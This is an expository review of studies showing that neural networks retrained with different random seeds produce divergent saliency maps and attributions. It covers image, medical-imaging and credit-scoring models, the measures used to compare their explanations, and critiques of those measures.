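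Averaging maps across networks also reduces the noise. If n networks have independent deviations, the variance of their average at each pixel is σ²/n. The spread therefore shrinks by a factor of √n while the mean map stays the same, so the ratio of the mean map to the spread grows by √n. This ratio is about 5.5 times that of single maps for averages of 30 networks, and about 7 times for averages of 50. If the ratio for single maps is 0.59, two separate averages of 26 networks each would have a cosine of about 0.9 by the conversion above. However, such an average may not explain any one network.

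Different kinds of noise can produce the same ratio, such as fine speckle all over the picture and a highlighted area that moves from the wheels to the headlights. Only the second would change a viewer's conclusion. Differences in scale also lower the ratio. If half the networks have gradients exactly twice as large as the rest, the ratio is 3, even though all the maps have the same pattern. Woerl and colleagues therefore also looked at the maps themselves and calculated structural similarity for four photographs. Structural similarity ranked the attribution methods in much the same order as the ratio did.

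### The consistency score

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, in *Agree to Disagree*, wanted a measure that responds to small changes, which in their view cosine similarity misses. They compute two networks' maps for a set of test images and train a classifier to tell from a map which network it belongs to. The classifier is a logistic regression, which multiplies every score in the map by a fixed weight and decides by the sum. If its accuracy is M, the separability of the two networks is

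S = 2 × |M − 0.5|

and the consistency score is 1 minus the average separability over all the pairs of networks compared. An accuracy of 0.5 is guessing and gives a score of 1. For pairs of small MNIST networks with different seeds, the accuracy was about 0.975, so S is 2 × 0.475 = 0.95 and the score is 0.05.

Two networks can have a consistency score as low as 0.05 even when their maps are nearly identical. For example, their maps might differ only in one corner pixel, which is always 0.001 in the first network's maps and −0.001 in the second's. No viewer would notice the difference, and the top-k overlap and cosine similarity would be almost perfect. But the classifier can always identify the network from that pixel's sign, so the consistency score would be 0.

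Many offsets that are almost useless to the classifier individually can have the same effect together. Suppose the two networks' maps of any MNIST image differ only by a fixed offset at each of the 784 pixels, equal to 0.14 times the standard deviation of that pixel's score across images. From a single pixel, a classifier could name the right network only 53 percent of the time. If the pixels vary independently and follow a normal distribution, combining all 784 separates the two networks by 0.14 × √784 = 3.92 standard deviations, and the best possible accuracy is 97.5 percent. The consistency score is again 0.05, yet the two maps of any one image have a cosine of about 0.99. Real pixels are not independent, but this simplified example shows that maps can look the same and still have a score of 0.05.

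The score can also be high when the maps differ, because the classifier receives the maps one at a time and never compares two maps of the same image. Suppose one network highlights the wheels in half of the car photographs and the headlights in the other half, and a second network does the reverse. The two maps of each photograph differ, but the two sets of maps are alike overall, so the classifier can only guess which network produced a given map, and the score is 1.

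Watson and colleagues describe the accuracy M as the average *training* accuracy from ten-fold cross-validation, which fits the classifier ten times and leaves out a different tenth of the data each time. If M is the accuracy on the maps used for fitting, it may be too high. When each map has more pixels than there are maps, a linear classifier can usually separate any two groups perfectly by memorising them. Comparing a network with itself does not reveal this problem, because no classifier can separate identical maps and the accuracy is always exactly 0.5, as it was in their tests. A better check is to swap the two networks' labels for a random half of the images and fit the classifier again. Any accuracy above 0.5 on the training maps is then mostly due to memorisation. Measuring accuracy on the left-out maps would largely avoid the problem.

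### Controls for a fair comparison

Whichever measure a researcher uses, differences between maps can have causes other than retraining, such as a change of test inputs. Caraker and colleagues tried to measure the effect of changing test inputs, though not with neural networks or single-input maps. They trained 50 models with XGBoost, a program for gradient-boosted trees, on a breast cancer dataset with 569 samples and 30 features. They ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP value over many test samples. When each seed had its own split into training and test data, 162 of the 435 pairs of features were unstable, or 37 percent. When every model had the same training data and test set, the number fell by more than a third, to 102, or 23 percent. The researchers attribute the difference to the changing test sets, but the training data changed too, so the experiment can't separate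 the two effects.

Apicella and colleagues compare only inputs to which both networks give the same label, which is also necessary. But this filter removes the inputs on which the networks disagree most, and it removes more of them for some pairs of networks than for others. A reported overlap is therefore easier to interpret alongside the share of inputs that passed the filter.

Caraker and colleagues also measured the explainer's sampling noise. They ran Kernel SHAP 20 times on one small neural network trained on the breast cancer data. Each run used a different random sample of 50 background rows, which supply replacement values for hidden features. Across these runs, 11 percent of the feature pairs were unstable, and with 200 background rows this fell to 4 percent. Across 20 retrained networks, 87 percent of pairs were unstable, so sampling noise explains little of the variation. The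 average flip rate was also much lower for repeated explanations of one network with 50 background rows (0.03) than across networks (0.28). Some of the 87 percent may still come from changing data splits, which Caraker and colleagues name as a general weakness of their experiments.

Finally, even runs with the same seed often produce different maps on graphics processors, which may add numbers in a different order each time. Computers round after every addition, so the order slightly affects the sum, and training can amplify such differences over thousands of steps. If two runs with the same seed have a top-k overlap of only 0.9, then an overlap of 0.85 between different seeds is little evidence that the seed matters. Apicella and colleagues recommend recording the random states for initial weights, data order and dropout separately, along with the software, the hardware and any settings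 that force deterministic computation.

It is also useful to check whether changing the seed has any effect, because sometimes it has none. When Caraker and colleagues turned off XGBoost's random sampling of rows and columns, all 50 seeds produced identical rankings.

A large number of comparisons can make an average overlap look more precise than it is. One hundred networks form 4,950 pairs, which gives almost five million map comparisons across 1,000 test images, but these all come from only 100 independent training runs. To estimate how much the average might change in a new experiment, a researcher should resample whole networks rather than treat every pair as a separate observation.

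## Image classifiers trained again from scratch

Researchers have compared the saliency maps of retrained classifiers for everyday photographs, handwritten digits, X-rays and brain scans. Most of these experiments date from 2019 to 2024 and use convolutional networks. In some of the medical experiments, researchers fine-tuned every copy from a network already trained to classify photographs, instead of training it from scratch.

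### Everyday photographs

Woerl and colleagues (2023) trained 30 copies each of three convolutional networks, VGG19, ResNet18 and ResNet101, on CIFAR-10. They did the same on Imagenette at 128 by 128 pixels. Each copy had its own initial weights and sequence of mini-batches. For each of seven attribution methods, they computed the signal-to-noise ratio for each image outside the training set and averaged the ratios. The table gives the main results for the 30 copies of ResNet18 trained on Imagenette, all of which were about 88 percent accurate. The last column converts each average ratio into the approximate cosine between two copies' maps of the same photograph.

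| Method | Signal-to-noise ratio | Approximate cosine |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.386 | 0.13 |
| Input gradient | 0.589 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.695 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 0.997 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM, earlier layer | 1.171 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 2.363 | 0.85 |

Below a ratio of 1, the spread across the copies is larger than the map they have in common. Only Grad-CAM exceeded 1, and not in every case. Its last-layer ratio was 0.816 for VGG19 on CIFAR-10 and 3.171 for ResNet101 on Imagenette. The input gradient's ratio stayed between 0.435 and 0.589 throughout. Ratios just below and just above 1 differ little, however, and LIME's 0.997 is an average over only 50 photographs, so another sample could easily have put it above 1.

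These averages include photographs that some copies mislabeled. The mislabeling is unlikely to explain the low ratios, because Woerl and colleagues found no correlation between the ratio and the quality of the predictions.

Part of Grad-CAM's advantage probably comes from its coarse maps. ResNet18's last convolutional layer has 1/32 of the image's resolution on each side, so a 128-by-128-pixel image yields a 4-by-4 grid. Two Grad-CAM maps therefore have to agree on only 16 scores, while two gradient maps have to agree on more than 16,000. At the earlier layer, the grid is 16 by 16 and the ratio is half as large. But that layer also responds to simpler visual patterns, so the finer grid may not be the only reason for the drop. A researcher could test the effect of grid size by averaging the other methods' scores over the same 16 squares and recomputing their ratios.

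Smoothing maps within one network does much less to make the retrained networks' maps agree. SmoothGrad adds random noise to an image many times and averages the resulting maps, which removes speckle. Woerl and colleagues applied it to integrated gradients. On Imagenette, the ratio was 0.681 with smoothing and 0.695 without for ResNet18, and 0.470 with smoothing and 0.577 without for ResNet101. On CIFAR-10, smoothing raised the ratio somewhat for all three networks. The smoothed and unsmoothed figures come from different samples of images, so small differences mean little. SmoothGrad averages over noisy versions of an image, but the retrained networks compute different functions, so there was little reason to expect it to remove the difference between their maps.

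SHAP had the lowest ratio for all three networks on both datasets. Woerl and colleagues don't regard this as proof that SHAP is a bad method, because a method that accurately singles out the features a particular network uses may also make the effect of that network's initial weights more visible. Sampling noise could also have lowered SHAP's ratio. The paper treats every method as deterministic, so if the SHAP software drew random samples, the resulting noise would have counted as spread between networks. The same applies to LIME.

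To check whether their fast training schedule had caused the noise, the researchers trained 30 more copies of ResNet18 on Imagenette with ordinary stochastic gradient descent for 30 epochs (passes through the training set). These copies were slightly less accurate. Their ratio for the input gradient was 0.79, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.38, compared with 0.26 before. The exact figures therefore depend on the training recipe, but the spread was larger than the common map with both recipes.

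A set of pictures in the paper shows, for each method, two copies' maps of the same photograph of an English springer spaniel. Woerl and colleagues searched by hand for large variations, as they did with the golf ball, so the ratios better indicate how far maps usually diverge. The researchers think even the last-layer Grad-CAM maps of the dog differ enough that people might interpret them inconsistently.

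Martins (2021) used many more copies but simpler pictures. She trained 200 copies each of small networks with three, four and five convolutional layers to classify cartoon faces by features such as glasses or facial hair. She compared gradient and occlusion maps and found potential problems in some cases.

Woerl and colleagues didn't test vision transformers, leaving them for future work. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and relates every patch to every other, whereas a convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels first. The ratios for VGG19 and the two ResNets therefore don't show whether a transformer's maps would vary more or less.

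### Handwritten digits and a kernel machine

Watson and colleagues (2022) compared neural networks with a support vector machine, a kernel method that scores a new image by its similarity to selected training images. They trained these classifiers on MNIST, changing the random seed, the order of the training data or the dropout rate between runs but keeping the same split into training and test images. They explained the predictions with SHAP and computed the consistency score, which is 1 if a second classifier can't tell from the attributions which trained copy produced them, and 0 if it always can.

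| Classifier | Accuracy | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 94.1% | 0.94 |
| Ensemble of ten ResNets | 99.1% | 0.22 |
| Fully connected network | 98.1% | 0.07 |
| Network with two convolutional layers | 99.0% | 0.07 |
| Network with one convolutional layer | 98.3% | 0.03 |
| Network with Gabor filters | 95.0% | 0 |
| ResNet18 | 99.4% | 0 |

One network had to use Gabor filters, striped patterns that imitate the response of cells in the visual system, in its first layer. Watson and colleagues expected such low-level features to resemble human vision more closely, but the second classifier could still identify every copy. ResNet18, the most accurate single network, also had a consistency score of 0, so high accuracy didn't make the attributions consistent.

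The paper's abstract gives an average consistency of about 33 percent for deep networks and 94 percent for kernel methods. These two figures come from different images. The 33 percent is the SHAP score of a single architecture, DenseNet-121, on chest X-rays, and the 94 percent is the support vector machine's score on digits. When both kinds of classifier learned the same digits, the gap was wider, with 0 to 7 percent for single networks. Each score also rests on little data. Watson and colleagues divide by the number of comparisons, which was between 2 and 12. (A table caption calls the same number the number of models.)

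Changing the dropout rate, unlike changing the seed, changes the training procedure. The seed determines which units the program switches off at a given step, while the rate determines how many it switches off on average. The distinction hardly affects the conclusion here, because Watson and colleagues also list the scores by type of change. For the fully connected network, the score was 0.066 when only the seed changed, 0.062 when only the data order changed and 0.069 when only the dropout rate changed. For the network with two convolutional layers, the three scores were 0.056, 0.052 and 0.091.

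The ensemble of ten ResNets scored higher than a single ResNet18 but was still far from consistent. This is compatible with the calculation that averaging the maps of many networks makes them much more alike, because a small, regular offset between two ensembles' maps is enough to keep the consistency score low. A second kind of ensemble, with three members, scored 0 when Watson and colleagues explained it with integrated gradients.

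They argue that the inconsistency comes from the networks and not from faulty explanations. To support this, they measured infidelity, which is the error in predicting from the attributions how the output changes when the input does, and sensitivity, which is how much the attributions change when the input changes slightly. Across all the experiments, consistency correlated only weakly with infidelity (0.4) and sensitivity (−0.3). These correlations are limited evidence because they come from so few architectures. The results with integrated gradients are better evidence, because this method has no sampling noise and depends only on the function that a network computes. The copies of the network with two convolutional layers had a score of 0 with integrated gradients, so they must have computed different functions.

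Watson and colleagues also compared the layers of such copies by looking for shared patterns in how their units responded. The final layers were very similar, as expected, since the networks' labels matched for nearly every digit. The convolutional layers were much less similar. The copies therefore produced the same labels through different intermediate patterns, although they may still have relied on the same strokes of each digit.

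Training a support vector machine is a convex problem with a single best solution, so the seed and the order of the data can't affect an exact result. Even with randomly assigned training labels, each run would arrive at the same meaningless solution, and the consistency score would be 1, apart from sampling noise in SHAP. The support vector machine's high score therefore doesn't show that the classifier is robust, although Watson and colleagues call consistency "a strong surrogate to model robustness" and worry that inconsistent networks rely on accidental correlations rather than causes.

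Watson and colleagues describe another example in their introduction, in which networks trained to diagnose pneumonia had learned to detect a metal token that radiologists place in the picture. The token indicated the hospital, and some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. A support vector machine that relied on the token would do so in every run, and its attributions would always highlight it. The comparison on MNIST does support a narrower claim, that the divergence depends on the training method and is not inevitable for accurate classifiers.

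Even that comparison is imperfect, because the support vector machine's accuracy varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points when the data order changed and 0.4 when the seed changed. Exact solutions for identical training data would all have the same accuracy, so some runs may have stopped before reaching the minimum, or the runs may not have used exactly the same examples.

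### X-rays and eye photographs

Watson and colleagues used 77,483 chest X-rays from a public collection, 47.2 percent of them labeled as showing edema, a build-up of fluid. They fine-tuned copies of DenseNet-121, a 121-layer network, to an average accuracy of 75.7 percent. The consistency score was 0.33 with SHAP, so the second classifier identified the right copy about 83 percent of the time. With integrated gradients, the score was 0.17 and the classifier was right about 92 percent of the time. Combining three networks, each trained on part of the data, raised the accuracy to 80.8 percent but left the SHAP score almost unchanged at 0.34.

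These scores are higher than those of the digit networks, but that doesn't mean X-ray networks have more similar maps. The X-ray copies all started from the same pre-trained weights, which may have kept them closer together. Their maps may also vary more between patients, which would make it harder for the second classifier to recognise a copy.

The paper shows the differences between two copies' SHAP maps for three X-rays chosen at random. Some differences lie over the lungs and heart, and others in the background. Watson and colleagues suspect that the background differences reflect accidental correlations that each copy learned separately. They could also be noise in directions in which X-rays hardly vary, which would not affect any real patient's diagnosis.

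Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) examined more directly how similar two copies' saliency maps look in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. A radiology journal published the study in October 2021, with "(Un)Trustworthiness" in the title changed to "Trustworthiness". The researchers used 10,675 chest X-rays labeled for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and 14,863 labeled for pneumonia. For each condition, they trained two copies of InceptionV3, a convolutional network, and one DenseNet-121, all starting from weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

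The two copies performed about equally well. Given a random X-ray with pneumonia and a random one without it, one copy gave the X-ray with pneumonia the higher score 93.6 percent of the time, and the other did 94.0 percent of the time. For pneumothorax, the figures were 88.9 and 90.7 percent.

Arun and colleagues used eight methods to make the copies' saliency maps, then compared the maps by structural similarity. The methods were the input gradient, integrated gradients, smoothed versions of both, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network), Guided Grad-CAM (which combines the previous two), and XRAI (which divides the image into regions and scores whole regions using integrated gradients).

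A method passed the study's lower standard if the average similarity was above 0.5. For two copies of InceptionV3, two of the eight methods passed for pneumothorax (XRAI and Guided Grad-CAM) and four passed for pneumonia (the same two plus Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation). When the second network was DenseNet-121, none passed for pneumothorax and three passed for pneumonia. XRAI had the highest similarity in all four comparisons. The study also tested whether the maps located the disease and whether they changed when the researchers randomised the network's weights. Every method failed at least one test.

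The limit of 0.5 is arbitrary. The researchers chose it as the midpoint between no similarity and identical maps, but unrelated maps can score well above zero. The study includes two better points of comparison. One is the similarity between a single network's maps of different X-rays. The other is the similarity between a trained network's map and the same network's map after the researchers replaced all its weights with random numbers. The table shows both for XRAI and SmoothGrad, the methods with the highest and lowest similarity between retrained copies.

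| Maps compared | XRAI, pneumothorax | SmoothGrad, pneumothorax | XRAI, pneumonia | SmoothGrad, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same X-ray, two retrained copies | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| Same X-ray, trained and random weights | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Different X-rays, one trained network | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.32 |

For pneumothorax, the two copies' XRAI maps of one patient were hardly more alike than one copy's maps of two different patients, and less alike than the maps of a trained network and a network with random weights. XRAI takes its regions from the X-ray itself, so much of the similarity between two XRAI maps probably comes from the image rather than from what the networks learned. For pneumonia, the copies' XRAI maps were more alike than the maps in either comparison, so training had given the copies something in common. For both conditions, two copies' SmoothGrad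 maps of the same X-ray were less alike than one copy's maps of different X-rays.

The study's higher standard was the similarity between two retrained networks that learned to mark the location of the disease. For pneumothorax, two such networks had a similarity of 0.976, and every saliency method scored much lower. For pneumonia, the figure was 0.802, and only XRAI exceeded it, with 0.836 between two copies of InceptionV3. The pneumothorax networks were trained on outlines showing which pixels to mark, whereas a classifier is trained only on a label for the whole X-ray, which doesn't specify which part of the picture it should use. The outlined areas are also small, so most of each output is probably empty, which inflates structural similarity.

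The study trained only two copies of InceptionV3 per condition, so it can't show how much the similarity varies between pairs. For pneumothorax, SmoothGrad maps were more similar between InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121 than between the two copies of InceptionV3. This surprised the researchers, but more pairs might have reversed the result. The ranking of the methods is also uncertain. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), a shorter study by the same group, compared pneumonia networks by rank correlation and found that Grad-CAM, not XRAI, had the most similar maps across the two architectures.

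Photographs of the back of the eye gave similar results. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compared networks for diagnosing glaucoma, using seven saliency methods and five copies of each architecture. For VGG19 and InceptionV3, the median correlation between two copies' maps of the same image was generally between 0 and 0.25. The medians were higher for ResNet50 and Xception. However, each copy was trained on a different part of the data. In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three quarters of their images, so some of the disagreement may come from the remaining quarter.

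*Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* compared the peaks of saliency maps for chest X-rays with areas that experts had marked. The overlap, measured as the area common to both regions divided by the total area they cover, varied substantially across five training runs that differed only in their initial weights. Accuracy also varied, so some of the variation in overlap may reflect better and worse networks.

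### Brain scans

The most informative retraining experiment on brain scans also tested whether altering the regions important to one copy of a network would affect another copy. In *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks*, Thibeau-Sutre, Colliot and colleagues (2019) trained a convolutional network to distinguish Alzheimer's patients from healthy people using maps of the probability that each point in the brain contains grey matter, which shrinks in the disease. They then searched for the smallest and smoothest set of points where restoring grey matter would make the network classify patients as healthy. They computed one such set, called a mask, for a whole group of patients.

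Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues trained the network five times on the same patients with different initial weights. To compare two masks, they added up how strongly each mask altered each of 120 brain regions and computed the cosine between the two lists of totals. The average cosine across runs was 0.69, and it was only slightly lower, 0.65, when the split of patients into training and validation sets also changed. They conclude that the initial weights and the training process affected the masks far more than the choice of patients did. The 2022 review *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* notes that performance did not change between the retrained networks.

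To check the method, the researchers kept a trained network fixed and recomputed its mask with patients from a separate Australian study. In five comparisons, the cosine between the two masks was between 0.89 and 0.99. The search for a mask was therefore quite stable, and most of the difference between retrained copies must have come from the networks.

Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues then applied the mask from one run to the network from another. Restoring the grey matter in the masked regions reliably made the mask's own network classify patients as healthy, but the other network still gave Alzheimer's an average probability of 0.82. This is stronger evidence than a difference between two pictures, because it shows how each network responds to the same change. However, a brain with artificially restored grey matter is not a natural scan, so the two networks could respond differently to such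 images and yet respond alike to real patients.

The researchers also compared the 0.69 with results for individual patients. For a single network, the masks of two different patients had an average cosine of 0.80, and those of two scans of the same patient had a cosine of 0.94. They infer that retraining changes the highlighted regions more than switching patients does. But they penalized size and roughness 100 times as strongly for the individual masks as for the group masks, so the two kinds of mask are not strictly comparable.

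At a coarser level, the masks from the experiment with five different divisions of the data were similar. Each had at least one hippocampus and one parahippocampal gyrus among its five most altered regions. Both regions are important for memory and shrink early in Alzheimer's disease. The fusiform gyri appeared in four of the five lists and the amygdalae in three, while the putamen and the thalamus appeared in only one. A doctor checking whether the network used the memory regions would have received the same answer from every run, but the other regions on the list would have varied.

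In *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*, Eitel and Ritter (2019) compared occlusion, guided backpropagation, the gradient multiplied by the input, and layer-wise relevance propagation to find which gave the most repeatable maps for Alzheimer's disease. According to the review *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020), they trained the same model several times, averaged each run's maps and measured the distance between the averages. The distance was about ten times as large for occlusion as for the other three methods. The review attributes this to the larger area that occlusion covers, so the distance partly reflects the size of the highlighted area, not only disagreement about its location.

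Layer-wise relevance propagation was the most repeatable of the four methods, including when Eitel and Ritter compared the ten highest-scored brain regions. It is also the method that can give different maps to two networks that compute the same function, so its repeatability doesn't establish that it describes the networks more accurately. Eitel and Ritter compared maps averaged over many scans, so the maps for an individual patient may have differed more than the reported distances suggest.

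A later study with ten seeds reports a more negative result, but it also has problems. In *Understanding the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Biomarker Research* (2024), Shi, Wang and colleagues trained a network with five convolutional blocks on scans of 166 people with Alzheimer's disease and 512 healthy people. They tested six methods, including Grad-CAM and a gradient-based form of SHAP. For each method, they treated the ten networks as raters and computed the intraclass correlation, which measures how well raters agree. No method scored above 0.5. They also show two maps of one person, with the same area scored positive in one and negative in the other.

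The networks' overall accuracy was 75 percent. Since 75.5 percent of the people in the study were healthy, labeling everyone healthy would be about as accurate on a test set with the same mix. Shi and colleagues report much lower accuracy for the patients than for the healthy group. The maps may therefore have differed because the networks had learned little about the disease.

Shi and colleagues' measure also leaves out location. To allow for networks that had learned different features, they sorted each map's scores from highest to lowest and compared scores of the same rank, wherever in the brain they occurred. Two maps with the same set of scores would therefore agree perfectly even if they highlighted opposite sides of the brain, and maps with the same pattern could disagree if one had much larger scores. The low correlations show that the strength of the attributions varied between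 seeds, but only the example images provide evidence that their location changed.

Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues suggest that too few scans may cause unstable maps, and that more data might help. *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning* describes training with far more scans, 10,000 in each of 20 repetitions, to classify people by age and gender. The maps came from the input gradient and from occluding one brain network at a time. The paper calls its estimates of each region's relevance robust, even though the training data changed between repetitions. The size of the dataset may be the reason, but the task was also different, and scores for whole brain regions leave less room for disagreement than scores for single points.

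## Credit models and the reasons they give

A lender may give an applicant an attribution from its credit model as the reason for a refusal. Lenders retrain their models as new repayment data come in, so an applicant who reapplies may be assessed by a different network. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* that periodic retraining can make explanations less consistent and erode trust in the decisions.

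### One applicant, two refusals

Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose predicted risk of default is above 20 percent, and the average applicant's risk is 12 percent. Two retrained networks both predict a 27 percent risk for one woman. Shapley values divide the 15 percentage points above the average among three facts about her.

| Fact | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Many open credit lines | +8 | +3 |
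| Short time in her job | +5 | +4 |
| Late payment last year | +2 | +8 |

For simplicity, each network adds up these contributions. The lender uses the first network, so the refusal letter lists her credit lines as the main reason. She closes credit lines until she has as many as the average applicant, which removes the 8 points. The first network would now predict 19 percent, and the lender would accept her.

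But by the time she applies again, the lender has switched to the second network. In that network, closing the credit lines lowers her predicted risk by only 3 points, to 24 percent, so the lender refuses her again. The second letter names the late payment, which she can't undo. Both letters correctly described the network in use at the time.

### German Credit and six other datasets

Black and colleagues proved that classifiers can assign identical labels yet have unrelated gradients, and they also measured how much the gradients of real networks differ. Two of their seven datasets concern credit. German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants, and the other covers 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. The other five datasets cover income, epileptic seizures, doses of the blood thinner warfarin, photographs of clothing, and images of colon tissue.

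For each tabular dataset, they trained 500 networks with different random seeds and another 500 that were each trained without one record. They then drew 24 networks at random from each group and compared the input gradients of all 276 pairs for every person in the test set. The table shows the average overlap between each pair's five highest-scored columns, next to the overlap expected by chance, which is five divided by the number of columns.

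| Dataset | Columns | Chance | Different people, one network | Same person, different seeds | Same person, one record removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 61 | 8% | 20% | 27% | 49% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 32 | 16% | 55% | 76% | 91% |
| Income | 96 | 5% | 46% | 83% | 89% |
| Seizures | 178 | 3% | 14% | 12% | 25% |

On German Credit, the saliency maps of two networks trained with different seeds shared 1.35 of their top five columns on average. Chance would give 0.41 (5 × 5/61), so the overlap was about 3.3 times the chance level but less than one column above it. One network's maps of two different applicants shared one column on average. Networks that differed by one training record instead of the seed shared 2.45 columns, so the paper's statement that similar models agree on "less than two" of the top five holds only for changes of seed.

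German Credit is an extreme case. Its networks had about 17,000 weights, judging by the layer sizes Black and colleagues list, but only 700 training examples. The Taiwanese networks had about 1,600 weights and 22,500 training examples, so their data constrained them far more. The German Credit networks were also only about 73 percent accurate, and approving everyone would be almost as accurate because 70 percent of the people in that dataset are good credit risks.

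The way German Credit represents categories may exaggerate the disagreement further. The data describe each applicant by 20 attributes, but the researchers gave every category its own yes-or-no column, making 61 columns in total. Housing becomes three columns: "rents", "owns", and "lives for free". If one map highlights "rents" and another highlights "owns", this counts as a disagreement in the overlap measure, although a letter based on either map would mention housing. Also, because exactly one of the three columns applies to each person, adding the same amount to all three weights and subtracting it from a constant changes the network's gradient but no applicant's score.

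Black and colleagues also included people to whom the two networks gave different labels. On German Credit, the 24 networks did not all agree on the label for 57 percent of the test applicants, compared with 8 percent for the Taiwanese customers. Including only people with matching labels would probably have raised the overlap, most of all on German Credit.

As a remedy, they replaced the single network with a "selective ensemble" of networks that vote on the label. The ensemble returns a label only if a statistical test rules out a tie between the two leading labels, and otherwise abstains. At the usual 5 percent threshold, five networks are too few even if they all agree, because five coin tosses all match 6.25 percent of the time. With ten networks, at least nine must vote for the same label. Ensembles of ten abstained on 29 percent of German Credit applicants and 4 percent of Taiwanese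 customers. Whenever two ensembles both returned a label, the labels matched.

Combining networks also roughly doubled the agreement between attributions, on average. If the lender uses the whole ensemble to make decisions, the averaged attributions describe the model in use. But when the ensemble abstains, someone has to make the decision and supply the reasons.

Ley and colleagues tried to get this benefit from fewer trained networks. On each of five financial datasets, they trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their initial weights. They enlarged small ensembles with slightly altered copies of each network, or with networks sampled along a low-error path between two trained ones. They report improvements of up to fivefold over plain ensembles with the same number of trained networks. They left out weight decay and dropout because these might have limited the variation, so networks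 that a lender trains with either may disagree less than theirs did.

### When the predictions agree but the reasons don't

A borrower is more likely to see the top few reasons than a full list of attributions. In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (2022), Brunet, Anderson and Zemel therefore estimated how often a person's top reasons would change if the lender switched networks. They used the Taiwanese card data, the Give Me Some Credit dataset on serious loan delinquency, and a car insurer's claims data. For each dataset, they searched 408 combinations of model type and settings for the best one, then trained it 100 times, changing only the seed for the initial weights and the order of the data.

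They computed Shapley values for 1,000 people who were not in the training data. Every network received the same random samples, so two identical networks would have had identical attributions. They compared each person with the average applicant in one version and with 100 applicants drawn from the data in the other. The table shows how often two networks differed.

| Dataset | Top three differ, average applicant | Top three differ, 100 applicants | Opposite sign, average applicant | Opposite sign, 100 applicants |
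|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese credit cards | 72.1% | 51.1% | 7.9% | 2.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 54.1% | 35.6% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Car insurance claims | 48.1% | 43.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The "top three differ" columns use a strict standard that counts a single new feature or changed sign as a difference. The rate on the Taiwanese data was 51.1 percent, but if every difference had been the replacement of one feature, the average overlap would still have been 83 percent. A tiny change in the network can cause such a replacement if a person's third and fourth reasons have almost equal scores.

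An opposite sign, where a feature among the top three for at least one of two networks raises the predicted risk in one and lowers it in the other, is harder to dismiss. Brunet and colleagues imagine an applicant who learns that her existing lines of credit counted heavily against her, although a trivially different model would have counted them in her favour. Such contradictions were rare when only the seed changed, but far more common among the best 3 percent of all the models from the search, which also differed in type and settings. On the Taiwanese data, with the average applicant as the reference, the rate was 7.9 percent when only the seed changed and 46.6 percent among the best models. A lender who switches to a new kind of model at the next update therefore risks more contradictions than a lender who only retrains the old model.

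Brunet and colleagues also worked out when signs can reverse in a linear model. Suppose a lender accepts any model whose mean squared error is within 0.01 of the lowest, and a column is standardised and uncorrelated with the others. With no penalty on the weights, the column's coefficient can be up to 0.1 above or below its best value, so a best value of 0.05 could become negative. If the column has a correlation of 0.9 with another, the range widens to about 0.23 on either side. Credit data contain many such columns, including repayment records for successive months. Retraining a linear model normally leads back to the best value, but retraining a neural network is not guaranteed to do so.

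Brunet and colleagues tested whether people with more uncertain predictions also had less consistent top-five reasons. If so, a lender might be able to find the people with unstable reasons by looking for unstable predictions. They measured epistemic uncertainty, which is the entropy of the networks' average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. It is zero if all networks predict the same probability, and about 0.53 bits if one of two networks predicts 10 percent and the other 90 percent.

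On the card and insurance data, the consistency of the reasons had almost no relationship with the uncertainty of the predictions, with rank correlations between −0.17 and 0.23. On Give Me Some Credit, the correlations were between −0.34 and −0.58, so the reasons tended to be less consistent when the predictions were uncertain. For one card customer, the networks predicted similar risks, but an earlier month's repayment status was among the top five reasons in some networks and had the opposite effect in others. About 90 percent of the people tested had more consistent reasons than this customer.

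Brunet and colleagues explain the weak relationship by noting that a function's value and slope at a point can vary independently. Sending only borderline cases to a human reviewer would therefore miss many applicants who would be given different reasons after a different training run.

### The Bank of England paper

In the Bank of England staff working paper *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation*, Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues (2023) also used the Taiwanese card data. They trained networks with different seeds, numbers of training epochs, learning rates, hidden layer sizes and optimisers (the rules for updating the weights). For each pair of networks, they computed the average absolute difference between the predictions and, separately, between the SHAP values. They rescaled each set of differences so that the most similar pair scored 100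 and the least similar 0.

After Kumar and colleagues accounted for the changed settings, the average similarity was 73.9 for predictions and 52.8 for explanations. They conclude that the networks make similar predictions for different reasons. These two averages can't establish that, because each scale is set by its own most and least similar pairs. If the SHAP values of all pairs differed by between 0.001 and 0.003, an average difference of 0.002 would score 50, although the explanations would be almost identical. A single pair with very different predictions would push the prediction scores of all other pairs towards 100.

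A different seed lowered the prediction score by 8.3 points and the explanation score by 3.9. These numbers have the same problem of scale, so the larger drop doesn't show that predictions were less stable either. Both effects were statistically significant, which supports the narrower claim that the seed affected both scores.

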